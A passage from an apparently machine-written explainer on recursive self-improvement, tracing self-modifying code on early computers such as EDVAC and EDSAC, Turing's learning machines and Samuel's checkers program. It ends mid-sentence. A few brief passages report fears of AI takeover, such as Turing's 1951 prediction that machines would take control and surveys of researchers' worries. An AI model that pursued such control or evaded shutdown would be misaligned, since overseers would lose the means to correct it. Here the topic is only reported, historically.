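# Recursive self-improvement: from self-modifying code to a central fear about AI

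## What recursive self-improvement means, and what it is often confused with

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves itself or a successor, and each gain increases the ability to make the next. For most of its history, the idea was speculation about the future. According to Conitzer (2026) in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, that changed recently because AI can now program, do mathematics and research, and work on a task for long periods. Companies are starting to pursue the idea, and many of the people involved are asking whether humanity should start the process at all.

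Many more people than those are uneasy about AI. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, though the question was about AI in general, not self-improvement. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable systems.

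Programs that rewrite themselves are about as old as the modern computer. Around 1950, programmers routinely wrote them to save memory or to work through a list of numbers, and the practice caused no alarm. "A program that changes itself" describes both those programs and the recursive self-improvement that many people now fear, so the description is too broad to rely on.

People use the word "self-improvement" for at least four things: a program changing its own instructions as its author specified, a program adjusting its own parameters by learning, a system designing or training its successor, and improvement that raises the ability to improve. Only the last is recursive in the sense meant here, and it can happen without any program changing its own instructions. Researchers also conflate these meanings. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists "self-refine",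 "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" among the labels that obscure large differences in ambition and risk.

### Programs, weights and compute

A program is a list of instructions for a computer. Each instruction does something small, such as adding two numbers, copying a number, or jumping to another place in the list if a result is negative. The computer's memory is a long row of numbered slots, and a slot's number is its address. A typical instruction consists of an operation and an address, so "add 200" means "add the number in slot 200 to the running total".

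Inside the machine an instruction is itself a number. In nearly every computer since the late 1940s it sits in the same memory as the data, so a program that can change data can in principle change instructions as well. (Modern operating systems often block this by protecting the part of memory that holds the program.)

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and nearly everything they can do depends on numbers called weights. A network takes its input as numbers, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the products, and passes the results through many further layers of the same kind. The program that runs a network can be quite short, but the network may have many billions of weights. A training program sets these weights, not a person. It feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the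 error, and repeats this with the next example.

All of this takes compute, the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI systems. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Better methods also let developers do more with the compute they already have. According to the report, the compute needed to match the best image-recognition system of 2012 has fallen about threefold a year. An AI system could therefore contribute to AI progress by helping to design faster chips or by finding a training method that gets more out of existing ones.

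That work usually produces a successor, a new AI system that an earlier one helped to design or train. The earlier system may keep running unchanged.

### Changing its own instructions

Self-modifying code is a program that changes its own stored instructions while it runs. Suppose a program has to add up a hundred numbers stored in memory slots 200 to 299. Its author can write a hundred separate "add" instructions, or write one that adds the number in slot 200 and another that raises the slot number in the first by one, and have the computer repeat the two a hundred times. The first instruction changes on every pass, but the program never gains any ability beyond adding up the hundred numbers, which is what its author wrote it to do.

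For example, when an Android phone starts up, the core of its operating system, the Linux kernel, rewrites parts of its own code in memory to suit the phone's processor. This makes the phone work better, so in a loose sense the kernel has improved itself, but people wrote both the alternative pieces of code and the rule for choosing between them.

Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, puts self-modification on the lowest of three levels, below self-improvement and recursive self-improvement. He describes it as a way to hide a program's workings from a competitor or a virus from detection software. This description leaves out early programmers, who used self-modification to save resources, but his main point, that the changes leave the underlying method alone, still holds. *ReSI* (2026), a paper on making AI systems safer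 through repeated updates, still relies on his three levels.

### Learning

A junk mail filter gets better as its user marks messages. Each mark changes some of the numbers the filter uses to score messages, so it catches more junk the next week. Nobody specifies the new numbers in advance, but the procedure that adjusts them stays fixed. After ten years of marked messages, the filter may be excellent at spotting junk, yet it will be no better at learning to spot junk than it was on the day it was installed.

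*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of research on robots, makes the same distinction using the example of grasping. A programmed robot closes its gripper as instructed, while a learning robot gets better at grasping through practice. A robot counts as recursively improving only if something also revises the improver, the part that turns practice into skill. The review writes ordinary learning as φₜ₊₁ = φₜ, where φ is the learning process, because each round of practice can change the robot's grasping but leaves that process the same.

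A chatbot can appear to learn when it finds and corrects a mistake in a draft answer, but its weights stay the same and the correction may not carry over to the next conversation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) calls changes that end with the episode "local improvement" and distinguishes them from changes that a system carries into later use.

### Building a successor

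A machinist can use a lathe to cut the parts of a more accurate lathe. AI developers similarly use one AI system to write code for the next, search for better network designs, or help lay out the chips that the next system will train on.

The "self" in self-improvement fits this case loosely, since the old and new systems are different systems. Genewein and colleagues mean nothing philosophical by the word, only that the process is applied to its own kind of product, AI working on AI. Yampolskiy had earlier noted that if each generation replaces most of the previous one's code, it is hard to say what the "self" is. He suggested reading RSI as "Recursive Source-code Improvement" to avoid the problem.

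For self-improvement to be recursive, a system must help build a successor that is itself better at building successors. A lathe can help make a new lathe that cuts finer parts but is no quicker at making lathes. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes much current practice as similar to this. AI agents make training and running models more efficient, but the research process that finds those savings doesn't become more efficient. If that process stays the same while research gets harder, further progress takes more and more human effort.

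Yampolskiy hesitates to call it self-improvement when human researchers use better and better software to build AI, because the researchers do not change. He accepts an "indirect" form of recursive improvement by mixed teams of people and machines, and reserves "direct" for a system that makes all the modifications itself.

### Improvement that raises the ability to improve

Reinvested interest is the everyday example of recursion. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes a friend who earns $100,000 a year and buys a ten-year bond for $10,000. The bond pays $500 a year, which the friend spends. He believes this is recursion because he has used some of his earnings to raise his earning power. But his yearly income rises only once, to $100,500, so his total earnings still climb in a straight line, very slightly steeper than before.

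Now suppose he holds $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvests 80% of the interest in more bonds. His holding grows by 4% a year. Each year's growth increases the interest he earns the next year, so the money doubles in a little under 18 years.

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, proposed a way to tell the two apart by imagining that the friend receives an unexpected $10,000. If he spends it all, the windfall makes no lasting difference, but if he reinvests it, his earning rate goes up and stays up. Yudkowsky then applied the test to computer chips, which engineers design with the help of computers, by asking how much Intel's progress would slow if its engineers had to work on ten-year-old machines. He guessed that a doubling would take perhaps 19 months instead of 18, because computing power was not what held the engineers back. A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern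 chip design on the hardware of 1998, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would pay to link many old machines together. He acknowledged that he did not work at Intel, and the exchange did not settle the question about chips. But the test is easy to apply to AI, by asking how much an AI company's research would slow if its staff had to go back to last year's model.

Yampolskiy requires that a recursively self-improving system "gets better at getting better". He points out that almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but that this does not make it better at improving itself. To meet the requirement, it would have to engineer a faster kind of memory rather than buy more of the existing kind.

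A real self-improvement loop can also produce very little improvement. Yudkowsky's *Recursion, Magic* (2008) gives the example of an optimizing compiler, a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run and makes those instructions faster. An ordinary optimizing compiler can speed itself up by compiling its own code, but repeating the process brings no further gain, because the faster version does exactly the same job and produces the same output.

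He then considers a compiler that always runs out of time before it has tried every possible speed-up, so that a faster version does find more. If the first pass makes it 20% faster, the new version does 20% more work in the same time and finds a speed-up of 24%. The next finds 24.8%. Each extra gain is a fifth of the one before, so the total, 20 + 4 + 0.8 + 0.16 and so on, never passes 25%. This assumes that speed-ups are proportional to search time, which Yudkowsky calls unrealistic. In Yampolskiy's illustrative figures for the same experiment, 20% on the first pass and 3% on the second, the gains run out sooner.

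So a process can be recursive without being fast. The economist Robin Hanson made this point in the discussion under *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He wrote that if the word means a loop in which each factor encourages the next, it is an open question whether growth accelerates, and if it means accelerating growth, it is an open question whether any given loop qualifies. The definition at the start uses the first sense, in which each gain raises the ability to make the next, and how strongly it does so has to be measured.

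*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) bases experiments on these distinctions. Let L be a learner, such as a robot's controller, P a procedure for training learners, and J a performance score.

- If a changed learner L′ scores higher than the old one, J(L′) > J(L), the robot acts better. Nothing follows about its ability to improve.
- To show that a new training procedure P′ is better than P, the experimenter starts both from the same untrained learner L₀, gives them the same resources, and checks that J(P′(L₀)) > J(P(L₀)).
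- Above the procedure sits an improver, which takes a record of past failures and produces a training procedure. For recursion the improver has to revise itself, and the revised version has to beat its parent. It also has to beat a revision of the same parent made without the knowledge that the improver had picked up along the way.

The comparison without the acquired knowledge is included because a revision might succeed for reasons unrelated to earlier gains, in which case the improvement would not be recursive.

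None of these tests requires a program to edit its own instructions. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that recursive improvement can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for further improvement. A laboratory whose AI helps train a better AI researcher, which then helps train a still better one, would qualify even if none of its systems ever altered its own code. The 1950 program that raised 200 to 201 does not qualify, although it altered itself constantly.

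The boundary between recursive self-improvement and learning is less clear. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing against itself. Its search through possible continuations found better moves than its network would have chosen alone. Training taught the network to choose such moves directly, and the improved network then guided a better search. Genewein and colleagues count this as recursive improvement through data, although the program's design never changed, and they also cite AlphaZero as a case where the gains levelled off. By the stricter standard of the robot review, with its fixed φ, AlphaZero was only learning. Both descriptions are accurate, and the choice between them depends on whether a network that produces better training data for itself counts as having become better at improving itself.

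### Dates

In 1945 John von Neumann described a computer, the EDVAC, that would hold its instructions and data in one memory. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and called the result an "intelligence explosion". Recursive self-improvement has been defined as a growing capacity to improve, a definition that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Yudkowsky's 2001 writing on "seed AI", a first AI built to understand and rewrite its own design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom adopted the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In June 2026 Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic used it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and added, "We are not there yet". *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) includes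 the quotations from Good, Bostrom, and Favaro and Clark.

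## How early programs changed their own instructions

### One memory for instructions and numbers

The University of Pennsylvania built ENIAC, an electronic computer, for the US Army between 1943 and 1946. At first, operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and turning switches, rather than by storing a program in memory. Some earlier machines read their instructions from punched paper tape, but Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill (1957) point out in *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer* that tape would have been too slow for electronic circuits. To run at full speed and still switch quickly between problems, an electronic machine needed its instructions in a fast memory.

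ENIAC's fast writable memory held just 200 decimal digits but used 11,000 of the machine's nearly 18,000 vacuum tubes, according to *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014). ENIAC's designers, Presper Eckert and John Mauchly, then came up with a much cheaper memory, the mercury delay line, which holds digits as pulses of sound travelling through a tube of mercury. In a 1946 lecture, Eckert estimated that ENIAC's cables, switches and number tables held another 7,000 or so digits of program and data. With delay lines, he saw no reason to store that information separately. Some problems need a long program and few numbers, and others need the reverse, so with a single memory the designer did not have to guess how much space to give each.

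Von Neumann, a mathematician who advised the team, had reasoned similarly in his "First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC" (1945). The problems that interested him needed a lot of data and relatively little code, so a single memory could hold both and keep the machine simple. He suggested this tentatively, writing that it was "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ".

These engineering reasons had little to do with programs changing themselves. The University of Manchester's *Stored-program Computers* (1997), however, describes self-modification as the benefit people saw at once when Manchester got its first such machine working in 1948. Haigh and colleagues find that some experts of the 1940s noted this benefit, but that most discussion was about memory, cost and simplicity. They think self-modification came to look like the main point only later, after computer scientists had connected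 these machines with Alan Turing's theoretical work. Eckert's lecture and the First Draft support their account of why designers chose a shared memory, but once programmers had one, they altered instructions all the time.

### Changing addresses in the 1945 design

The machine in the First Draft could hardly have run a useful program without self-modifying code. Godfrey and Hendry, in *The Computer as von Neumann Planned It*, describe the design in modern terms. Its memory had 8,192 slots of 32 binary digits each. An instruction that used the memory contained a 13-digit binary address, enough to number every slot. The machine could jump to another place in the program, but it had no conditional jump, which would let it jump only if, say, a result was negative. It also had no special equipment for loops and no way for an instruction to use the slot whose number the machine had just calculated.

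Programs had to do all of this through address modification, which means changing only the part of an instruction that specifies which memory location to use. To read the next number in a table, a program calculated the number's address and wrote that address into the instruction that would read the number.

A conditional jump took a few more steps. The program put two possible destination addresses into the arithmetic unit's two input registers, which are small stores for numbers in current use. A special operation then copied one of the addresses to the output register, depending on the sign of the previous result. The program stored that address in a jump instruction a little further on, and the machine went there when it reached the jump. A loop ended in the same way, with the start of the loop and the instruction after it as the two destinations.

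Von Neumann also limited these changes. One of the 32 digits in each slot marked the contents as a number or an instruction. A program could replace the whole contents of a slot marked as a number, but only the address in a slot marked as an instruction. It could turn "add 200" into "add 201" but not into a jump. Haigh (2013), in *'Stored Program Concept' Considered Harmful*, remarks that the report which supposedly founded the stored-program computer "specifically forbade unrestricted code modification".

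The marker digit also let programmers place constants among the instructions, because when the machine came to a number while working through a program, it loaded the number into the arithmetic unit. It would therefore be a mistake to see the rule as an early safety measure. The rule also left a gap in the design, because ordinary storing could not put instructions into memory in the first place. Godfrey and Hendry presume that the input equipment, which von Neumann had not yet specified, would have done this.

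Von Neumann tested the instruction set by writing a program to sort data. Knuth (1970) explains in *Von Neumann's First Computer Program* that he chose sorting because the machine could clearly do arithmetic, but it was less clear that its instructions gave enough control over a complicated process. The sorting program is probably the oldest surviving program for a stored-program computer, and it already modified its own instructions.

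Nobody built the machine described in the First Draft. The EDVAC that the University of Pennsylvania completed had 44-digit slots and no marker digit. Von Neumann's own group, at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, planned a different computer in 1946. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann gave it a conditional jump and two ways of storing a result: one replaced everything in a slot, and the other replaced only the address in an instruction. Haigh and colleagues report that this design dropped the old limit, so a program could overwrite any part of an instruction. In a note to Shustek's *Message from Len Shustek re Stored Program*, Haigh adds that the limit was also gone from the 1946 design for the ACE computer by Turing, who soon had more ambitious ideas about machines that altered their own instruction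 tables.

Burks and colleagues let programs change the addresses in their instructions because a programmer can't always know in advance which memory slot an instruction will need to read. For example, a program that calculates the path of a shell might need to look up the density of the air in a table. The right entry depends on the shell's height, which the program calculates as it runs, so the program itself has to put that entry's address into the instruction.

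Mauchly gave a more general reason at a symposium at Harvard in 1947. A long calculation involves far too many operations for any memory to hold a separate instruction for each, but it repeats the same short sequences with small variations. If one instruction can modify another, the program needs each sequence only once. The machine takes over what Mauchly called "the burden of explicitly writing out and coding the successive variations".

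### Adding a hundred numbers

EDSAC, a computer at Cambridge University, ran its first programs in May 1949. Its memory had 1,024 slots of 17 binary digits. Wheeler, one of its programmers, explains in *The EDSAC Order Code* that an instruction filled one slot, with five digits for the operation, one spare, ten for the address, and a last one to show whether the instruction dealt with a short or long number.

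Programmers wrote an instruction as a letter and an address. "A 100" meant "add the number in slot 100 to the accumulator", the register in which EDSAC built up its sums. In binary it looked like this:

11100 0 0001100100 0

The ten digits in the third group are the number 100. Adding 1 at the last of those ten digits gives

11100 0 0001100101 0

which is "A 101". The machine needed no special equipment for this, because the circuits that added numbers could add to an instruction just as well.

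The program below, adapted from a fifty-number example by Wilkes and colleagues, adds the numbers in slots 100 to 199. Before it starts, the accumulator and slot 0, which will hold the running total, must both contain zero. Slot 2 must contain a 1 that lines up with the last digit of the address in an instruction. Slot 10 must contain "A 200", which the machine never carries out and uses only as a number for comparison.

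| Slot | Instruction | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | A 0 | Adds the running total to the empty accumulator |
| 21 | A 100 | Adds the number in slot 100 (this instruction will change) |
| 22 | T 0 | Stores the new total in slot 0 and clears the accumulator |
| 23 | A 21 | Loads the instruction in slot 21 as if it were a number |
| 24 | A 2 | Adds 1, which makes it "A 101" |
| 25 | U 21 | Writes "A 101" into slot 21 and keeps a copy in the accumulator |
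| 26 | S 10 | Subtracts "A 200" from the copy |
| 27 | G 20 π | If the result is negative, clears the accumulator and goes back to slot 20; otherwise carries on to slot 28 |

On the first pass, the subtraction in slot 26 gives 101 − 200, or −99, so the machine goes back to slot 20. Slot 21 now contains "A 101", so the machine adds the second number. On the hundredth pass, it adds the number in slot 199 and changes the instruction to "A 200". The subtraction then gives zero, and the machine moves on with the total in slot 0.

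A hundred separate "add" instructions and one to store the result would have run faster, taking 101 steps instead of the loop's 800. But they would have filled about a tenth of EDSAC's memory, and adding a thousand numbers this way would have left almost no room for the numbers. The loop takes eight slots for its instructions and two for its constants, however long the list is.

When the program finishes, slot 21 holds "A 200", so running the program again would add whatever is in slot 200 to the old total and stop after one pass. To prevent this, a careful programmer kept a spare copy of "A 100" and started the program with two extra instructions that put it back in slot 21.

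### The same loop with an index register

In 1949, a team at Manchester University found a way to step through a table without changing the instructions. They gave their computer, the Manchester Mark 1, an extra register whose contents the machine could add to an address just before using it. They called it the B-line, and most people now call it an index register. EDSAC later got one too.

With an index register, a program needs five instructions to process the same hundred numbers. The version here is in EDSAC's code, where an S after the A makes the machine add the contents of the index register to the address.

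| Slot | Instruction | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | B 100 | Puts 100 into the index register |
| 21 | BS 1 S | Lowers the index register by 1 |
| 22 | AS 100 | Adds the number in slot 100 plus the index register |
| 23 | J 21 | Goes back to slot 21 unless the index register has reached zero |
| 24 | T 0 | Stores the total in slot 0 |

On the first pass the index register goes down to 99, so the machine adds the number in slot 199. It then works backwards through the list, ending with the number in slot 100. The machine adds the index register's value to the address while the instruction travels from memory to the control unit, so the instruction stored in slot 22 remains "AS 100" throughout and the program can run again without repairs.

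This version is also faster, taking 302 steps instead of 800. The first program used the same accumulator to add numbers and to alter its instruction, so on every pass it had to store the total and load it again. This version can keep the total in the accumulator until the end.

ENIAC provides further evidence that programs could do without self-modification. In early 1948 its operators converted it to run programs from read-only memory. Although these programs could not alter their own instructions, Haigh and colleagues found that ENIAC ran a complicated one with conditional jumps, calculated addresses and a subroutine called from more than one place. The machine could look up an address in a register or another slot, so it did not need the address modification that von Neumann had relied on in 1945.

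### The Wheeler jump

Altering an address was the most common kind of self-modification. But EDSAC had no marker digit to protect the rest of an instruction, and its programmers also changed operations. The best-known example is the Wheeler jump, named after David Wheeler.

Self-modification solved a problem with subroutines. A subroutine is a self-contained piece of program for a common task, such as finding a cube root, that the main program can use whenever it needs to. Jumping to a subroutine is easy, but the machine then has to return to the place it came from, which is different each time. EDSAC had no hardware for storing that location.

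Wheeler solved this by having the subroutine write its own return instruction. *Programming the EDSAC* (Herbert, 2022) shows the steps. For example, suppose the main program has reached slot 60 with an empty accumulator and has to call a subroutine in slots 200 to 230.

| Slot | Instruction | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | A 60 | Loads a copy of itself into the accumulator |
| 61 | G 200 | Jumps to slot 200 if the accumulator is negative, which it is |
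| 200 | A 3 | Adds a constant, which turns "A 60" into "E 62" |
| 201 | T 230 | Writes "E 62" into slot 230 and clears the accumulator |
| 202–229 | | Do the work of the subroutine |
| 230 | E 62 | Jumps back to slot 62 if the accumulator is zero or positive |

The instruction in slot 60 contains its own address, which lets the subroutine work out where the call came from. The jump in slot 61 always happens because every "A" instruction starts with a 1, which EDSAC read as a minus sign when it treated the instruction as a number.

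Slot 3 always contained the constant "U 2". In EDSAC's code the letter A stood for −4, U for 7 and E for 3. Adding "U 2" to "A 60" therefore gives "E 62", because 7 plus −4 is 3 and 2 plus 60 is 62. This changes the instruction from an addition into a jump, which the rules of the First Draft would not have allowed. If the main program uses the subroutine again from slot 90, the same steps write "E 92" into slot 230.

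Until the first call, slot 230 held an instruction to stop. If a programmer's mistake kept the subroutine from writing its return jump, the machine halted instead of executing whatever came next.

Self-modification was common enough that EDSAC's designers added an instruction to help with it soon after finishing the machine. The instruction replaced the operation part of one instruction with that of another, so programmers no longer had to remember numeric values such as −4 for A and 7 for U. Wilkes and colleagues mention that many other machines had something similar.

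The index register also made it simpler to return from a subroutine. The main program could leave its own address in the register, and the subroutine could end with a jump to that address plus two. This worked without changing any instructions as long as the subroutine did not use the register for something else. Otherwise, the subroutine had to save the address first, which it did on EDSAC by writing an instruction near its own end to restore the address.

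### Why programmers gave it up

In the 1957 second edition of their textbook, Wilkes and colleagues wrote that EDSAC's programmers had once made "very extensive use indeed" of arithmetic on instructions. They reported that programmers still used it a good deal, even though EDSAC now had an index register. For that reason, and because many other machines had no index register, they taught the technique in full but marked the section as one a beginner could skip.

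The practice faded slowly. An internal IBM guide to programming the 1401, a popular business computer, still had an entry for a "Modify Address" instruction in March 1964 (IBM, 1964). By then most new designs had index registers and conditional jumps, so programmers had less and less reason to change an address by hand.

Returning from subroutines without changing instructions required a different invention, the stack. The Wheeler jump gave each subroutine a single slot for its return instruction. If a subroutine called itself, the second call would overwrite the first return address, and the machine could never get back to the main program. A stack is an area of memory where each call puts its return address on top of the earlier ones, and each return takes the top one off. Calls can then nest as deeply as memory allows.

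Sharing was another reason. In the 1960s several people began to use one computer at the same time, and keeping a separate copy of a program for each of them was wasteful. But they could not share a copy that altered itself. If two people ran the adding program from the same eight slots, one might be at slot 130 when the other reset the instruction to "A 100", and both totals would be wrong. Users can share an unchanging program as long as each has separate data. The operating system can also block writes to the part of memory that holds the program, which stops a faulty program from damaging its own instructions and makes it harder for an attacker to insert new ones.

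Self-modifying programs were hard to debug, too. A programmer looking for a mistake compares what the machine did with the written program, but the instructions on paper may no longer be the ones in memory. EDSAC's programmers put brackets round any instruction that would change, as a reminder. "The Story of Mel", a famous piece of programmers' folklore that Ed Nather posted online in 1983, is about a man who spent two weeks puzzling over a loop with no apparent way out. Mel, who wrote the loop, had refused to use the machine's index register. His program instead kept increasing the address inside one of the loop's own instructions, until the address overflowed into the operation part and turned the instruction into a jump just when the loop needed to end.

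Most programming languages gave programmers no way to alter instructions, and Haigh and colleagues write that people have regarded the practice for decades as "a serious breach of programming etiquette". It can also slow down modern processors, which fetch instructions well before they need them. If a program changes an instruction just before it is due to run, the processor may have to discard work and start again.

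Software that runs other software still has to write instructions into memory. A loader, for example, copies a program from a disk into memory as data, and then the processor runs it. EDSAC already had a loader, which read instructions from paper tape. If a programmer had written a subroutine as though it started at slot 0, the loader added the real starting address to each instruction that needed it. It stored each finished instruction using a "transfer" instruction, whose own address determined where the next one went.

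Just-in-time compilers go further and write new instructions while a program is running. Web browsers use them for JavaScript, the language of most interactive web pages. The browser tracks which parts of a page's program run most often and translates those into machine instructions. If one part has only added whole numbers so far, the compiler can produce a fast version that works for whole numbers and first checks for them. If the check finds another kind of value, the browser returns to a slower version that can handle anything. Unlike the EDSAC loop, a just-in-time compiler mostly writes new instructions instead of changing the running ones, but both rely on a program's ability to produce instructions as data and then run them.

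### Why nobody was alarmed

Wilkes and colleagues used worked examples and exercises to teach students to alter instructions, just as they did to teach them to count passes round a loop. They saw no need to explain why the practice was harmless, so any explanation of why it alarmed nobody must be inferred from how the programs worked.

The programmer had settled in advance how each instruction could change. In the adding program, the instruction in slot 21 takes 101 forms, from "A 100" to "A 200", and anyone could list them all before switching on the machine. A program that looked up the density of the air was less predictable. Its programmer did not know which address it would calculate, but had written the rule for calculating it and knew which table the address would be in. Wilkes and colleagues told beginners that in a program "every contingency must be foreseen", because a machine could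 not stretch its instructions sensibly to cover a surprise, as a person doing sums by hand could.

Programs sometimes changed in ways nobody had planned. A single wrong address could make a program write a number over its own instructions and then try to execute it. These errors were a nuisance and usually produced nonsense or halted the program.

None of the planned changes made a program better at changing itself. In the adding loop, the instructions in slots 23 to 27 do the rewriting, and they stay the same on every pass. EDSAC would have let a program overwrite those too. A programmer could have added instructions to change the constant in slot 2, for instance, so that the address went up by two each time. But the program had no way to try different versions of itself, measure which worked best and keep it, so being able to overwrite any instruction did not help it find a better one.

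## Learning machines and the first doubts about control

In February 1947, two years before EDSAC worked, Alan Turing described a machine that might improve its own instructions. He was lecturing to the London Mathematical Society about the ACE, the computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *The Essential Turing* (2004), Jack Copeland's collection of Turing's papers, includes the lecture.

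### Turing's self-altering instruction tables

Turing called a program an "instruction table", and for most of the lecture he treated changing one as an ordinary programming device. Near the end, he asked his audience to imagine a machine whose tables could modify themselves "if good reason arose". After the machine had run for some time, its instructions might have "altered out of all recognition", yet it might still be producing the results people had originally wanted, and much more efficiently. Nobody would have foreseen this progress when writing the original instructions. Turing compared the machine to a pupil who learns a lot from a teacher and adds much more through independent work, and he felt obliged to call such a machine intelligent.

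He did not explain how the machine would recognise a good reason. He said that letting it alter its own instructions provided a mechanism for learning from experience, but that this "does not get us very far". Memory was another obstacle. The ACE would hold about 200,000 binary digits, which he thought comparable to the memory of a minnow. He hoped a few million would allow real progress in a narrow field such as chess.

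Turing also expected computers to take over their programmers' work. He thought that once any programming technique became routine, somebody could write an instruction table to do it automatically. He joked that programmers might protect their jobs by surrounding their work with mystery and making excuses in "well chosen gibberish".

The following year Turing wrote a report for the laboratory, "Intelligent Machinery", in which he called the idea of a machine changing its own instructions "nonsensical", though convenient. He objected that a complete description of a machine gives the next state for every state it can be in, and that the contents of memory are part of the state. When EDSAC's adding loop turned "A 100" into "A 101", the machine moved to the next state its description required, and the description stayed the same. People can still call some operations normal and others self-modifying,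 and Turing thought it natural to do so when a computer overwrote its own instruction tables. But he warned that the idea was of little interest unless they drew the line carefully.

In the same report, Turing tried reward and punishment as one possible answer to what a good reason might be. He designed a machine with a table of what to do in each situation and left many entries blank. When the machine came to a blank, it picked one of two options at random and entered it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the teacher erased the provisional entries, and a "pleasure" signal made them permanent. He worked through this on paper and suggested writing the provisional entries in pencil and the permanent ones in ink.

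He trained one of these paper machines, with an external memory added, into a universal machine, which can carry out any computation given the right program and enough memory. But he found the method "perhaps a little disappointing". He first applied pain continuously while working out the machine's internal table from thousands of its actions. Then he decided what each entry should be, and rewarded or punished each choice until the table matched. Because the teacher had to know the finished design in advance, this machine could hardly surprise anyone as the one in the lecture would have.

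Turing also described programming as a search. Every program can be written as a number, so finding a program that does a certain job means finding a number with a certain property. He estimated that the number would normally lie between 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, a range with too many numbers to try in order. He pointed out that evolution had succeeded by searching through combinations of genes.

The laboratory's director dismissed the report as a "schoolboy's essay", and Turing never published it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing* attributes much of his lost influence on early AI research to his failure to publish and promote such work.

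### The child machine

Turing reached a wider audience with *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing a machine by whether it could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He thought the main difficulty would be writing the program. At his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, sixty people would need fifty years to write it, provided they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a much simpler program, like the mind of a child, and then educating it.

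Turing did not expect to get the child machine right at the first attempt. An experimenter would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared this to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who found the cause of a weakness could probably think of a change to correct it, while evolution relied on random mutations.

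So a person would improve the way the machine learned. But elsewhere in the paper, Turing wrote that a computer might help in "making up its own programmes" or predict what would happen if its own structure changed. It could observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively. He considered these "possibilities of the near future, rather than Utopian dreams". He did not ask what would happen if a machine took over the experimenter's job and repeatedly designed better learners.

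Turing came closest with a comparison to an atomic pile, an early nuclear reactor. In a small pile, the disturbance from an incoming neutron dies away, but in a large enough one it keeps growing until it destroys the pile. He suggested that most human minds are like the small pile, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a small proportion of minds, one idea can set off a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made "super-critical" in the same way, but admitted that the comparison was not a convincing argument.

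Turing also returned to how a machine that follows fixed rules can change its rules. He answered that the rules that change during learning are less ambitious, "claiming only an ephemeral validity". In his paper machine of 1948, for instance, the entries in the table changed, but the procedure for erasing them or making them permanent did not. He compared this to the United States Constitution, under which Congress can pass and repeal laws while the procedure for passing them stays much the same. But the Constitution also has a procedure for amending itself, and Turing did not discuss whether a learning machine might revise the rules by which it learned.

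The textbook for EDSAC's programmers told them to foresee every contingency, but Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He used this point to answer people who cited Ada Lovelace, not to warn of a danger. She had written in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing noted that she had not said it could do only that. He thought the stronger claim about machines looked strange, because most possible programs would make a machine do things nobody could make sense of.

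In about 1951 Turing was less relaxed about the consequences. In a talk called "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", he said that once machines began to think, it would probably "not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, he said, people should expect the machines to take control, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a BBC radio talk the same year, he considered keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but thought that people would feel greatly humbled even if this worked.

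In 1965 I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing breaking German codes during the war, argued that machines would overtake people by designing better machines. Turing had also expected machines to overtake people, but for other reasons.

### Checkers against itself

In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer research project at Dartmouth College on what they called "artificial intelligence". Self-improvement was the fifth of their seven topics. They wrote that a truly intelligent machine would probably carry out "activities which may best be described as self-improvement", that some schemes for this existed and deserved study, and that self-improvement could probably be studied abstractly as well. They gave the topic three sentences and did not mention any danger.

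Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, already had a small working example. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, his program had learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he did. The program changed only numbers, not its own instructions, unlike the learning program that Richard Friedberg was testing at IBM at about the same time.

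The program looked a few moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score, roughly of this form:

score = piece advantage + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆

Each x measured a feature of the position, such as how freely each side could move, and each w was the weight given to that feature. The program chose its move on the assumption that its opponent would make the replies that were worst for the program.

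To learn, it played as two players, which Samuel called Alpha and Beta. Beta kept the same weights throughout a game, while Alpha could change its weights after every move, in these steps:

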